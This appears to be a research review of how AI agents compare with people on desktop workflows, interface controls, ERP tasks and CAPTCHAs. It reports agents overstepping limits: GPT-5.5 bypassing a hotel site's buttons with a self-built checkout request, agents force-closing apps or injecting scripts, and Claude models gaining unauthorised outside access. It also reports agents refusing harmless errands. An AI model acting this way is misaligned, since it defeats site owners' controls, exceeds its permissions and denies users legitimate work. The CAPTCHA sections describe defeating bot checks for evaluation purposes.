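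The results for short tasks fit the horizon view less well. GPT-5, an older model, had a time horizon of more than two hours on METR's software tasks, yet GPT-5.5 completed only a quarter of the desktop tasks that take less than 45 minutes. Yuan and colleagues say their results don't align with those of Kwa and colleagues and that horizon trends carry over only partly to desktop work. Their data support this if it means that an hour of desktop work isn't equivalent to an hour of programming, but they are much weaker evidence that the time a task takes a human stops mattering on a desktop.

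### Clicking where the button used to be

In the hotel task, the user is going to Paris and wants the agent to open the booking page for a hotel called Le Meurice, select the Deluxe Suite and leave the personal details for the user to fill in. On the search results page, a pop-up offers $88 off for travelling tonight. It covers part of the page and drifts around the screen, and the agent has to close it before it can click on the hotel. One run went like this:

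1. The agent received a screenshot with the pop-up in the upper right.
2. It found the close button in the image and worked out its coordinates.
3. It clicked on those coordinates, but the pop-up had moved on while the model was reasoning.
4. The next screenshot showed the pop-up in the lower left, still open. The agent tried again with the new position and missed again.
5. In a later screenshot the pop-up was in the middle right. The agent noted that it kept reappearing.

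The agent understood the page and gave the right coordinates for its screenshot, but the screen had changed by the time it clicked. If a pop-up moves at 50 pixels a second and the model takes ten seconds to respond, the button will be up to 500 pixels away when the click lands. Thinking longer makes this worse because the screenshot gets older in the meantime.

A person would follow the button with the pointer and adjust as it moved. Yuan and colleagues say people do this effortlessly. This is surely right, although they report no human results for this step alone.

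The paper also describes the pop-up as a structural limit for agents that work from screenshots and argues that no amount of extra reasoning could overcome it, but two models got past it. According to the paper's table of examples, Claude Opus 4.7 encountered the moving pop-up and went on to the checkout page, though the paper doesn't explain how. The model may have made a lucky click or found another way to close the window.

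GPT-5.5 bypassed the pop-up. After repeated trouble with the pop-up and unresponsive buttons, the agent downloaded the website's code and searched it for the hotel's name. It found internal addresses that the site's buttons use, and used the browser's login session to send a request to one of them to open the checkout. Finally, it wrote a web address containing the hotel, room, dates and price. The checkout page appeared, and the agent received full marks.

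This is evidence that an awkward interface may not stop an agent. GPT-5.5 got around a step that is trivial for people by doing something few hotel guests could do. The user hadn't asked it to bypass the site's buttons, which are part of how the site controls what visitors can do. Yuan and colleagues found that agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of 216 runs, for instance by changing system settings or forcing applications to close. Opus 4.7 did this in 45 of its 108 runs and GPT-5.5 in 27 of its 108.

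Faster models should miss moving targets less often. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of response times, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That shortens the delay between looking and clicking but doesn't eliminate it. Neither company-reported scores nor the trackers show how the newer models do on the hotel task.

### The purchase order that changed

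In another task, where nothing on the screen moves too fast to click, the agent plays an accountant who has to fill in a purchase order form from several teams' requests. A manager has posted the rules, including budget limits and approved suppliers, in a team chat and has clarified some requests in private messages.

The rules then change while the agent works. As it reads one colleague's request, a notification appears for a new post in the finance channel. While it handles another request, the manager reverses an earlier decision about a camera for the marketing team. Later the manager admits two errors, raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000, and names a different hardware supplier.

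The last message can make both approvals and rejections the agent has already issued wrong. Suppose the agent had rejected a $1,500 computer for being over budget and approved a $900 screen from the old supplier. The computer might now be acceptable, while the screen no longer is. An agent that applied the new rules only to the remaining requests would get both wrong, even if it had read every message.

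Three models failed at different points:

- GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly. It overwrote a protected row when it should have added the approved purchases below.
- Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a late approval for a Salesforce purchase.
- MiniMax M3 missed the same approval, changed the protected row and included requests that should have been left out.

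Only the missed approval resulted directly from the changing messages. GPT-5.5 overwrote a row, which would have made the form wrong even if the manager had never changed anything.

Speed would improve an agent's chances with the pop-up but wouldn't help much here, because the agent has to check the chat again unprompted, work out which earlier decisions the news affects, and revisit them. Yuan and colleagues found that agents often treated messages as background noise and rarely used later evidence to fully correct a decision once it was part of the plan.

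Still, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each completed three of the ten tasks that changed partway through, a higher rate than either managed across the whole benchmark. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at taking in new requirements without losing track of the original request. But that claim is about messages a user sends directly to the agent, and an agent that handles those well could still fail to check a chat channel.

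### Handled, Blocked and Untested

Yuan and colleagues tagged each task with the challenges it contains, such as a moving screen, requirements that change or a need to ask the user. There are ten kinds, and a task can have several. For three models, the researchers then read each run and gave it one of three labels for each challenge:

- **Handled** means that the agent reached the challenge and dealt with it, including by a workaround that fits the task.
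- **Blocked** means that the agent reached it and failed because of it.
- **Untested** means that the agent never reached it, failed for some other reason or took a shortcut past it.

Scores alone can be badly misleading about these challenges. GPT-5.5 completed three of the six tasks with moving screens, its best result for any of the ten kinds of challenge and far above its overall rate of 13%. That score suggests it was unusually good at timing, but in one of the three, a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles, it inserted a script into the page that read the picture and pressed the keys. The researchers labelled that run Untested. By their definition, the run in which GPT-5.5 built its own checkout address should be Untested too.

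An agent can also deal with a challenge and still lose points. In the visa task, Opus 4.7 noticed that the applicant's bank certificate showed $12,000 when the programme cost $18,000. It stopped, asked the user for a new certificate, checked it and submitted the form. Asking the user was labelled Handled, but the run lost some credit because of a fault in how the grading software compared answers. MiniMax M3's run on the purchase order also lost points, but it was labelled Blocked because the agent failed to include the changes in the form.

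A Blocked label is close to a failure point because it ties the failure to a particular demand of the task. It is less exact, though, since it covers only the ten challenges the researchers chose in advance. The Untested label is very broad. It applies both to an agent that crashed in the first minute and to one that skipped the challenge and finished the task, although the second is probably much more capable.

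The labels also lead to different conclusions from the scores. Yuan and colleagues write that agents score lowest on challenges that require them to recover or keep track of information that isn't in front of them, but the raw scores don't show this. Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.5% on tasks with many items to track, above its 49.1% for the whole benchmark, and its worst results came on moving screens. Any evidence that hidden information is the main weakness therefore has to come from the labels, which depend on the researchers' judgment of why each run failed.

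### Bad clicks, skipped checks and faulty grading

Yuan and colleagues argue that agents fail because they lose track of requirements and don't check their work, and rarely because they can't operate a program. A separate analysis of the runs supports the point about checking. About 80% of Opus 4.7's runs and 83% of GPT-5.5's ended with the agent stopping too soon or declaring success without enough checking. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and repairing mistakes. In the expense claim, for example, a last look at the attachments might have revealed the missing images.

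Yet the same analysis found trouble reading or using the screen in 46% of Opus 4.7's runs and 20% of GPT-5.5's. A run can have several problems at once, so these figures don't show which problem decided the result. GPT-5.5 drafted this analysis, including the part about its own runs, and people then checked the draft.

Other audits found failures in both planning and execution. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 failed runs from five other benchmarks and found more errors in planning and checking than in carrying out actions. Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, divided more than 300 desktop tasks into over 2,800 subgoals to show where progress stops. Even Claude Opus 5 reached only 75.7% by this measure, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld. Dong found that misplaced clicks were among the main failures across models.

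Some of the failures weren't the agents' fault. Qian judged that 15.3% of the verdicts of failure were wrong, mostly because the grading software had rejected a valid result and otherwise because the task was broken. The research group Epoch AI had earlier found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks in the first OSWorld. In about 40% of the OSWorld 2.0 runs by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the analysis of runs flagged a possible mismatch between what the agent did and what the system recorded. This category is loose and includes expired sessions and missing files, so the share of results that were actually wrong is probably much smaller. Yuan and colleagues had two people complete every task before release, which should have caught impossible tasks, though not necessarily graders that reject unusual but correct solutions. Agents that edit files directly produce more of these solutions than people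 do.

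## Single interface controls, and one task through several interfaces

A long desktop workflow can fail because of one slider or date picker, and the score for the whole workflow doesn't show which one. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on one control at a time and compared their steps and times with a person's. The better agents passed most of the tasks, but all of them were much slower than the person. They did worst on some controls that people operate with a single drag.

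### Small tasks with a human reference

The benchmark covers 97 kinds of control, from buttons to code editors, with 30 web-page tasks for each. In one task, the page shows three similar tables, and the agent has to filter the invoices table to late payments in euros, then click that table's Apply button. It fails if it sets the right filters but never clicks Apply.

One person did all 2,910 tasks twice, and the researchers kept the shorter pass. These passes averaged 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds. They are probably a little quicker than first attempts, because the person had often just rehearsed the task. Two more people later did 278 of the tasks and completed all of them. The number of steps typically varied by only about 5% from person to person.

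Every kind of control has equal weight, although people click buttons far more often than they resize columns. The overall pass rates therefore don't estimate how well an agent would do on ordinary websites.

### Four ways to see a page

Guan and colleagues gave agents the same tasks in four ways:

- Raw pixels. The agent receives only a screenshot and gives the coordinates of each click.
- Numbered marks. The scaffold draws a numbered box around each control in the screenshot, and the agent gives a number instead of coordinates.
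- Accessibility tree. Along with the screenshot, the agent receives the page's controls as a text list and acts on each one through its ID.
- Browser-Use. This separate scaffold supplies a screenshot, a text version of the page's underlying structure and a larger set of tools. One step can contain up to four actions.

The first three share a scaffold, so differences between them come from the interface. Agents had 20 steps per task. For three of the models, the table gives the share of tasks passed and, in brackets, the share passed in no more steps than the person took.

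| Model | Browser-Use | Accessibility tree | Numbered marks | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.2% (56.1%) | 89.6% (74.7%) | 87.1% (73.2%) | 85.4% (65.0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.4% (40.6%) | 81.5% (56.5%) | 77.0% (49.6%) | 83.8% (48.1%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 87.0% (51.7%) | 83.1% (66.6%) | 78.5% (63.2%) | 48.9% (19.0%) |

GPT-5 mini's pass rate was 34 points lower when it worked from pixels than when it used the accessibility tree. The model and the tasks were the same, so the drop must have come from trouble reading the image or hitting the right spot in it.

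GPT-5.4 did better with pixels than with either the marks or the tree. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) describes a similar change over time. Early agents relied on numbered marks or a second model to find their targets, whereas newer ones write the coordinates directly.

Even for GPT-5.4, the better interface depended on how cluttered the page was. On uncluttered pages it passed 86.1% of tasks from pixels and 81.6% with the tree. On moderately cluttered pages it passed 72.6% from pixels and 82.3% with the tree. A developer who tested only on uncluttered pages might remove the tree and make the agent worse on cluttered ones.

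### Extra steps and extra time

Gemini 3 Flash with Browser-Use had the highest pass rate of any combination, 95.2%, but its pass rate within the human step count was only 56.1%. Even the lower figure overstates its efficiency relative to humans, because one of its steps could contain four actions. With the accessibility tree, the same model passed fewer tasks overall but more within the human step count.

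The human step count is a strict limit on tasks this short. The median task took the person two steps, so an agent that paused once to check its work could miss the limit. With twice as many steps allowed, Gemini 3 Flash's score rises from 56.1% to 85.3%. GPT-5 mini working from pixels improves much less, from 19.0% to 28.2%, so a single extra check doesn't fully explain its low score.

GPT-5.4 mini with numbered marks was the fastest set-up. It averaged 14.2 seconds on the tasks it solved, 3.7 times as long as the person took on the same tasks. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with the accessibility tree took 14.5 seconds, 3.6 times as long as the person. GPT-5 mini working from pixels took 71.8 seconds, 21.5 times as long.

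Newer agents can keep up with people on somewhat longer tasks. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, ran GPT-6 Astra on 50 tasks from the first OSWorld, where the median task takes people about two minutes. Astra scored 90.8% at its low reasoning setting and averaged about 90 seconds per task. An agent has much less time to match a person on a single control. In typical desktop set-ups, two to three seconds pass between an action and the next screenshot, so two actions would take about as long as the person's whole attempt, before counting the model's reasoning time.

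Reducing reasoning effort doesn't always save time. Aggarwal and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task at low reasoning effort and 268 at medium. At low effort it kept repeating actions that hadn't worked, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations, and the extra steps took longer than the additional reasoning would have.

### The controls that caused most trouble

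These six kinds of control had the lowest pass rates, averaged over six models and all four ways of seeing the page:

| Control | Agents' pass rate | Person's average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Table columns with adjustable widths | 24.4% | 1.7 |
| Movable divider between two panes | 38.3% | 1.3 |
| Slider with two handles | 39.9% | 1.9 |
| Text editor with formatting | 40.7% | 4.9 |
| Meter with an adjustable bar | 46.5% | 1.6 |
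| Picker for a range of dates and times | 48.9% | 10.5 |

Nine kinds of control took the person two steps or fewer, but agents' pass rates on them were below 60%. Guan and colleagues describe these as spatial tasks. That description fits the sliders and draggable lists, but one of the nine is the browser's ordinary drop-down list. They found no control that was hard for people and easy for agents. But the person completed every task, usually within seconds, so almost nothing in the benchmark could have counted as hard for people.

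A person dragging a slider watches the handle and stops when it reaches the right value. An agent working from screenshots usually sends the whole drag before seeing where the handle ended up, so, as with the moving pop-up, it can't adjust partway through. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini had to set a server's load meter to 42% on a bar about 100 pixels wide, where each percentage point was about one pixel. It chose the correct server at once, dragged the bar from 15% to 28%, and ran out of steps.

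Some failures on dragging tasks had little to do with dragging. On a board of movable cards, GPT-5.4 mini misread the order it was supposed to copy and concluded that the cards already matched. It spent all 20 steps reporting that it had finished and never moved a card. GPT-5 mini had to move "Editor" from one list to another but first moved "Admin" from the row above. It later moved Editor too, but never put Admin back.

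Guan and colleagues used software to label 8,864 failed runs by cause. It attributed 20.2% to missing the required value on a slider or similar control, and 19.9% to losing an open menu or a selection before finishing. These shares are approximate. The software classified slider failures as precision problems by default, unless the log contained evidence of another cause. Claude Opus 4.8 changed five of the 20 labels it reviewed.

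Averaging over the four interfaces also hides how much the difficulty of a control depended on which one the agent had:

| Kind of task | Browser-Use | Accessibility tree | Numbered marks | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drag and drop | 29.7% | 72.1% | 31.8% | 57.4% |
| Text and code editors | 83.6% | 67.8% | 49.7% | 46.4% |

Whether dragging or editing is harder for agents depends on the interface. Dragging was easier than editing for agents that used the accessibility tree or pixels, but far harder with Browser-Use, which couldn't reproduce some genuine drags.

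### The same business tasks through code and on screen

Agents can also skip the screen. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) introduced ERP-Bench, a set of 300 tasks in Odoo, a program that companies use to manage orders, stock and production. In one of the easy tasks, four customers want 32 sound panels and the warehouse has 27. Only two suppliers can deliver in time. Buying from the faster one would break a rule on profit margins, and the other has a minimum order of 11 panels. The agent has to work this out, place the purchase, and enter and confirm all four customer orders.

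Rana and Ivanov gave the same tasks to three kinds of agent. Coding agents wrote scripts that sent requests directly to Odoo. Browser agents used Odoo's web pages through the accessibility tree, without screenshots. Screen agents received screenshots and clicked on coordinates. The same program graded the final records in each case, and each agent had five attempts per task.

| Model and interface | Solved per attempt | Solved at least once in five | Cost per task |
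|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, code | 43.4% | 73.0% | $5.28 |
| GPT-5.5, browser | 9.7% | 23.7% | $17.65 |
| GPT-5.5, screen | 7.9% | 16.7% | $16.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, code | 30.8% | 60.7% | $5.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, browser | 28.8% | 44.3% | $76.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, screen | 23.7% | 38.3% | $32.71 |

Coding agents solved more tasks and cost less with both models, but the size of the advantage varied greatly. GPT-5.5 succeeded in more than four times as many attempts through code as through the browser. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in only slightly more through code, though its browser attempts cost about 14 times as much. GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.7 through code but worse through the other two interfaces, so the models' ranking depended on the interface.

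The agents also failed at different steps. Across all the models tested, 13% of the coding agents' failed attempts included an error in the customers' orders, such as a missing or unconfirmed order. The share was 66% for browser agents and 47% for screen agents. Entering an order is mostly filling in forms, which an office worker would probably find the easiest part of the job. Coding agents more often failed at planning, for example by scheduling production before the parts could arrive.

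Still, the interface didn't cause every failure in the browser or on screen. In one browser run, GPT-5.5 noticed a blank line in an order form and carried on without fixing it. Later in the run, it noted that a supplier would deliver too late, then ordered from that supplier anyway. The form may explain the blank line, but it is unlikely to explain the choice of supplier.

### How much the interface explains

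Rana and Ivanov note that they compared whole agent systems, so their results don't isolate the effect of the interface. The coding agents could write scripts and save files, while the others had a single tool for operating the page or screen. Browser agents could send up to seven actions at a time and screen agents up to 16. Every agent had an hour per attempt, which may have hurt the slower ones. Attempts that left no readable score counted as failures, and these were more common in the browser. Leaving them out would raise GPT-5.5's browser success rate only from 9.7% to about 10.8%.

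The choice of scaffold alone can make a large difference to cost. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) set out to measure the effect of a tool catalogue, comparing seven scaffolds on one software task. Even when none had the catalogue, two of the scaffolds cost 5 to 28 times less than the other five.

Agents can do worse through commands than on screen. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, gave agents 440 desktop tasks either on screen or through a fixed set of commands for each application. GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% on screen and 24.3% through commands. The best command-line agent, which used the newer GPT-5.5, reached 48.2%. The agents weren't allowed to write their own code to change the files, so a missing command could make a task impossible. After the researchers added commands to fill the gaps, the best command-line result rose to 69.3%. That is close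 to an upper limit, because they used the grading checks to choose which commands to add.

A model can score differently on two interfaces even when both are text and offer the same abilities. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) compared ordinary commands with MCP, a standard way of offering tools to a model. On simulated household tasks, the small model Qwen3-14B scored 56.7 with commands and 20.1 with MCP. On simulated shopping, it scored 59.5 with commands and 64.4 with MCP.

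The performance gap between screen and code interfaces may be closing. *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025), an early test of programming agents, found that agents working on screen did much better once they had direct access to the code editor's tools. Aggarwal and Welleck's 2026 paper compared screen and text control of Gemini Flash models on four kinds of navigation and image-marking task. Both versions offered the same operations. Their scores differed by four points or less, and the screen version did better on two of the four. This comparison isolates the effect of the interface much better than ERP-Bench does, but Aggarwal and Welleck built their screens for agents, and Odoo's forms are probably harder for agents to use.

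How difficult a task is for an agent therefore depends on the interface as well as the task, and a difficulty rating from people working on a screen may not apply to an agent working through code. ERP-Bench has no human baseline, but people would probably spend much of their time filling in its forms. A script can fill them in quickly, just as it can handle the 10,000 rows of data in the office tasks.

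The broad order of difficulty stayed the same across interfaces, although success rates differed. Rana and Ivanov labelled their tasks easy, medium or hard, based on features such as the number of orders and how scarce supplies were. Coding agents solved 70.5% of the easy tasks and 22.3% of the hard ones at least once in five attempts. The corresponding rates were 46.5% and 7.7% in the browser, and 56.0% and 9.5% on screen.

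## CAPTCHAs and other checks for bots

A CAPTCHA is a short test that a website uses to keep out automated programs, for instance before a visitor opens an account or submits a form. It is designed to be hard for programs, unlike the controls in *ComponentBench*, which are ordinary parts of web pages that happen to give agents trouble. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". The visitor may have to type distorted letters, pick out the photos of an animal or drag a jigsaw piece into place.

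Designers choose CAPTCHA tasks because people pass them and machines fail them, so CAPTCHAs are a biased sample of the tasks people find easy. Suppose people find 100 kinds of small task easy, and agents can do 90 of them. A designer will build CAPTCHAs from the other ten, and agents will fail nearly all of them. Someone who judged agents only by those CAPTCHAs would conclude that they fail most easy tasks, although they can do 90 of the 100.

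Websites also use checks that involve no puzzle, which score how a visitor moves the mouse or times their clicks, or examine the browser. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* that mainstream CAPTCHAs also rely on such signals in the background. Because behavioural checks estimate whether the visitor is a person, an agent can solve every puzzle and still fail them.

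### People and agents on the same puzzles

In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), an early comparison, people passed 93.3% of the puzzles and the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, passed 40.0%. Agents soon got much better at puzzles like these. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), Liu, Luo and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 reached 100% on a puzzle that involves picking out an animal, and 80–90% on a bingo puzzle where the player swaps two cells to complete a row.

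Some of the researchers who built the first benchmark therefore designed 27 new kinds of puzzle. In one, the visitor clicks on red dots as they appear. In others, the visitor chooses the cube that a flat pattern folds into, works out where the light in a picture comes from, or counts circles that are visible only because they move. The agents worked in a real browser through the Browser-Use scaffold and had one attempt at each puzzle.

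| Who attempted the puzzles | Attempts | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| People with a computing background | 268 | 98.8% |
| People without one | 216 | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 135 | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 519 | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 135 | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 519 | 1.3% |

The people with a computing background averaged 31 seconds per puzzle. The second group had only eight members, whose pass rates ranged from 66.7%, for a person in their eighties, to 92.6%. A website using these puzzles would have rejected about one in seven of that group's attempts, so the puzzles are not easy for everyone.

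Part of the gap comes from how the researchers selected the puzzles. They kept a kind of puzzle only if people passed more than 90% of a trial set and Gemini 3 Flash passed less than 30%. That rule would have allowed scores much higher than 3.2%, so it doesn't explain the whole gap, but it means the puzzles can't represent easy steps in general. With the same Browser-Use scaffold, Gemini 3 Flash passed almost none of the new puzzles but 95.2% of the tasks on *ComponentBench*. People completed every *ComponentBench* task, and people with a computing background passed nearly all of the new puzzles. Both sets were therefore easy for people, and the biggest difference between them was how the researchers had chosen them.

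Some of the failures were in operating the interface. In a jigsaw puzzle, one agent looked at the right part of the page but never dragged a piece, and it clicked Submit on its sixth step. More reasoning helped only a little, raising Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate from 0.6% at its lowest reasoning setting to 3.2% at its highest. GPT-5.2 ran at its maximum setting, and its eight correct answers cost about $390 each.

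Liu and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Flash a written hint for each kind of puzzle. Its pass rate on the red dots rose from 15% to 100%, so it could evidently click them all along but had gone about it the wrong way. On most other kinds its pass rate barely changed, and its overall rate rose only to 6.4%.

*Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further in isolating a cause. Each of its 600 puzzles is a three-second looping video of drifting dots. Some of the dots form a word-like string, an object or a moving human figure, which is visible only in motion because these dots move differently from those around them. People chose the right answer from six options 99.6% of the time. The best agent did so 16.8% of the time, about the same as the 16.7% expected from guessing.

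The researchers then removed the background dots without changing the page, questions or answers. They conclude that the moving background, rather than the web page or answer format, caused most of the difficulty. But the agents worked from screenshots, and the designers intended that no single frame would reveal the shape. As with the moving pop-up on the hotel site, the result may depend partly on how the agent receives images of the screen.

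### Right answers that fail the check

A website can reject a correct answer because of how the visitor reached it. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this affects eight models on ten kinds of puzzle, including sliders, jigsaws and images to click in a set order. The basic version of each puzzle required only the right final answer. Eight of the ten kinds also had a stricter version, which accepted an answer only if the agent's recorded actions fitted the intended way of solving the puzzle.

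| Model | Right answer | Right answer and accepted process |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |

Although Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of the three at finding answers, it was the worst at getting them accepted. Under stricter scoring, its pass rate fell from about 98% to 10% on sliders and from 96.5% to zero on tile-restoring puzzles. An evaluator who saw only the stricter scores might conclude that the model couldn't solve the puzzles.

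Some of the stricter rules catch real mistakes, such as illegal moves or repeated errors. Others test whether a click or drag looks like a person's, and failing those is a mistake only if the aim is to pass for a person. The combined score doesn't separate these two kinds of failure. Also, the more often people who solve the puzzles normally break the same rules, the less the score measures a lack of skill.

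### Agents that changed their answers

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of security tests in which a set-up error gave Claude models internet access and the models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In one test, according to *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026), Claude Mythos 5 encountered a CAPTCHA while trying to register with PyPI, an online index of Python software.

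Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes the technology site Gizmodo's description of the transcript. The model had to pick the shape that didn't match the others. It went over the same images repeatedly, questioned each conclusion and took so long that the puzzle expired. At another point it had trouble recognising that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window. It also considered whether the test was "broken by design".

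A person who wasn't sure would probably have guessed. A wrong guess usually loses only a few seconds, because the site offers another puzzle, but letting a puzzle expire wastes all the time spent on it. The model may well have been able to tell the shapes apart, since Anthropic describes an agent that couldn't settle on an answer. Anthropic also says the model eventually registered an account, so the expired puzzle delayed the run but didn't cause it to fail. This is one transcript, so it doesn't show how often a model of this ability fails such puzzles.

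Pogorelec describes a study from Bern University of Applied Sciences that provides a more controlled case of a model overruling a correct answer. The puzzle was a photo with a circular piece cut out and rotated. The visitor has to turn the piece to whichever of eight positions matches the rest of the picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven out of ten puzzles. GPT-4o and Grok each solved one, about what guessing would achieve.

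The two researchers then let the models call a small program that solved all ten puzzles correctly. GPT-4o and Grok relayed its answers and got full marks. Gemini changed some of them and lost a fifth of its score. In one puzzle, the picture lined up best at about 129 degrees, but the site accepted only multiples of 45, so the program correctly proposed 135. Gemini judged the picture to be slightly misaligned at that angle and changed the answer.

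If a fifth of the score means two puzzles, Gemini solved eight with the program's help, one more than it solved alone and two fewer than the weaker models. In the long desktop workflows, agents often failed because they didn't check their work. Here Gemini did check the program's output, but it read the picture less reliably than the program did. Ten puzzles are too few to show how common this problem is.

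In two other puzzles in the study, models found the answer but had trouble giving it. The first showed a screen full of coloured rings, and the visitor had to click the one with a gap. The models mostly failed, although they could describe the correct ring in words. One picked out a cyan ring near the bottom middle of the screen, but its coordinates were too inaccurate for the click to land. The second showed a grid of nine pictures. Grok found the insects but gave the wrong numbers for their squares, and once chose square ten, which didn't exist. With its reasoning mode on, it went from almost always failing to nearly perfect on the same pictures.

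### Checks that agents now pass

Agents do much better on older and more common puzzles. In the basic version of *HLL*, four of the eight models read distorted text without error, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90% across the ten kinds of puzzle. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested 2025 models on Google's reCAPTCHA v2, in which visitors pick squares from a grid of pictures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%.

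These results are bad for websites. Liu and colleagues consider even a 50% pass rate a critical failure, because a program needs only one success to get in. Both groups benefit from concluding that existing puzzles no longer work, since Roundtable sells bot detection and Liu and colleagues present their own puzzles as a replacement. The scores are still credible, because *HLL* found similar or higher ones with newer models.

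The evidence about the newest models is weaker. Schneier mentions unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game by Neal Agarwal that parodies CAPTCHAs, but he says it is hard to know what to believe. If true, this is impressive, since one of his readers reported getting stuck on the fourth level. However, completing the game doesn't show how the model would do on the puzzles that websites use.

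Agents can score high on old CAPTCHAs and low on new ones because designers replace puzzles that agents can pass with puzzles that they still fail. The best agent passed 40.0% of the puzzles in the 2025 benchmark and 5.9% in its 2026 successor. The score fell because agents had become so good at the old puzzles that the researchers had to look for new ones, not because agents had become worse. Designers want a wide gap between people and agents on the latest CAPTCHAs, and it could persist for as long as designers can find anything that people do better.

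### Everyday errands on live websites

On a real website, a check for bots is one step in a longer task. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday errands across 144 live sites, including ordering food, booking appointments and applying for jobs. To avoid placing real orders, the researchers blocked the final request before it reached the site.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest success rate, 33.3%, while GPT-5.4's was 6.5%. All eight models failed the same 68 errands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also judged each run, but human reviewers gave it almost the same success rate, 34.6%.

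A person had completed every errand in the same recording environment, typically in about four and a half minutes. This perfect record is partly a result of selection, because the researchers left out errands that required an identity document or a code sent by phone, and kept only those that somebody had finished. Still, the human runs show that a person using the same set-up could use these sites.

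The researchers read 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed runs to find out what had gone wrong. Some runs had more than one problem:

| Problem | Runs |
|---|---|
| Anti-bot wall | 8 |
| Stopped before the final submission | 7 |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| Chose the wrong product | 4 |
| Repeated actions in a loop | 3 |
| Made up personal details | 2 |

Anti-bot walls were the most common problem. If they affected the same share of all 102 failures as in the sample, leaving those errands out would raise the model's success rate from 33% to about 42%. This is a rough estimate, because the sample is small and some of those runs might have failed anyway.

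A bot check can hide whether an agent could have done the rest of a task. One agent, which used the model GLM-5, had to find a one-bedroom flat in Toronto on the property site Zillow and apply to rent it. Zillow stopped the agent with a check that the agent correctly recognised as protection against bots. The agent eventually moved to a different rental site but didn't apply for any flats there. Changing sites was a mistake, since the instructions named Zillow. But the run contains no evidence about whether the agent could have compared the flats or filled in the application.

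The runs that stopped just short of the end are harder to interpret. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe the pattern as hesitation before the final step, and many of the failures in six of the eight models came at that stage. In one of their main examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was buying a cleanser and a serum from an online shop. It put both in the basket, went to the checkout and entered a name and email address. The log ends with it typing the street address.

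That run lasted less than three minutes and the limit was 30, so the agent hadn't run out of time. It stopped partway through typing an address, which doesn't look much like a decision not to buy. Something may have interrupted the run, which would make this an environment fault. Other agents refused harmless errands that had real consequences, which the researchers attribute to the models' safety policies. An agent would score zero whether it was being cautious, was interrupted or was unable to finish.

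### Whether a refused visitor has failed

Whether an agent fails a task when a website blocks it depends on what the score is for. *ClawBench* is right to count this as a failure if the score measures how useful agents are on today's websites. Someone who asks an agent to order dinner gets no dinner if the restaurant's site blocks the agent, even if the agent could have filled in the order perfectly.

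The same score of zero can be a badly misleading measure of ability, because a site may refuse an agent simply for being automated. In OSWorld 2.0's terms, the step where the site refuses the agent is Blocked and every later step is Untested. An evaluator who counts all those steps as failed is assuming, without evidence, that the agent can't do them.

The agent might also have failed some tasks without any anti-bot checks. Four of the 26 failed runs included the wrong product, such as one box of 20 chicken pieces instead of the two boxes of ten in the reference order, and no anti-bot system caused those errors. Some checks also test skill. An agent that can't tell which shape is the odd one out has a real limitation, even if the site used the puzzle only to keep bots out.

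Stopping at a bot check can be the right thing to do. Site owners use these checks to keep automated visitors out, and an agent that recognises one, stops and tells the user has respected the owner's decision. *ClawBench* generally scores such a run as a failure, the same as one in which the agent clicked aimlessly until time ran out. A benchmark that rewarded only completed tasks could push developers to build agents that try to get past checks they should respect.

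Tests of dangerous capabilities carry the opposite risk, that failing a CAPTCHA will make an agent look safer than it is. People with a computing background passed Liu and colleagues' puzzles in about half a minute, so an agent's failure at one is weak evidence that it couldn't carry out the harmful steps that follow.

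## Whether difficulty measured on people carries over to agents

The comparisons so far point in different directions. METR's software tasks got harder for agents as they took people longer, and in the campus hacking contest the challenges that stumped most teams stumped most agents too. Yet agents failed nearly all of the newest CAPTCHAs, which people solve in about half a minute. Part of the disagreement is about what transfer means, since the word can cover at least three claims:

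- Ranking: tasks that are harder for people tend to be harder for agents.
- Scale: an hour of human time means the same for an agent in every kind of work, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour programming tasks also completes half of all one-hour office tasks.
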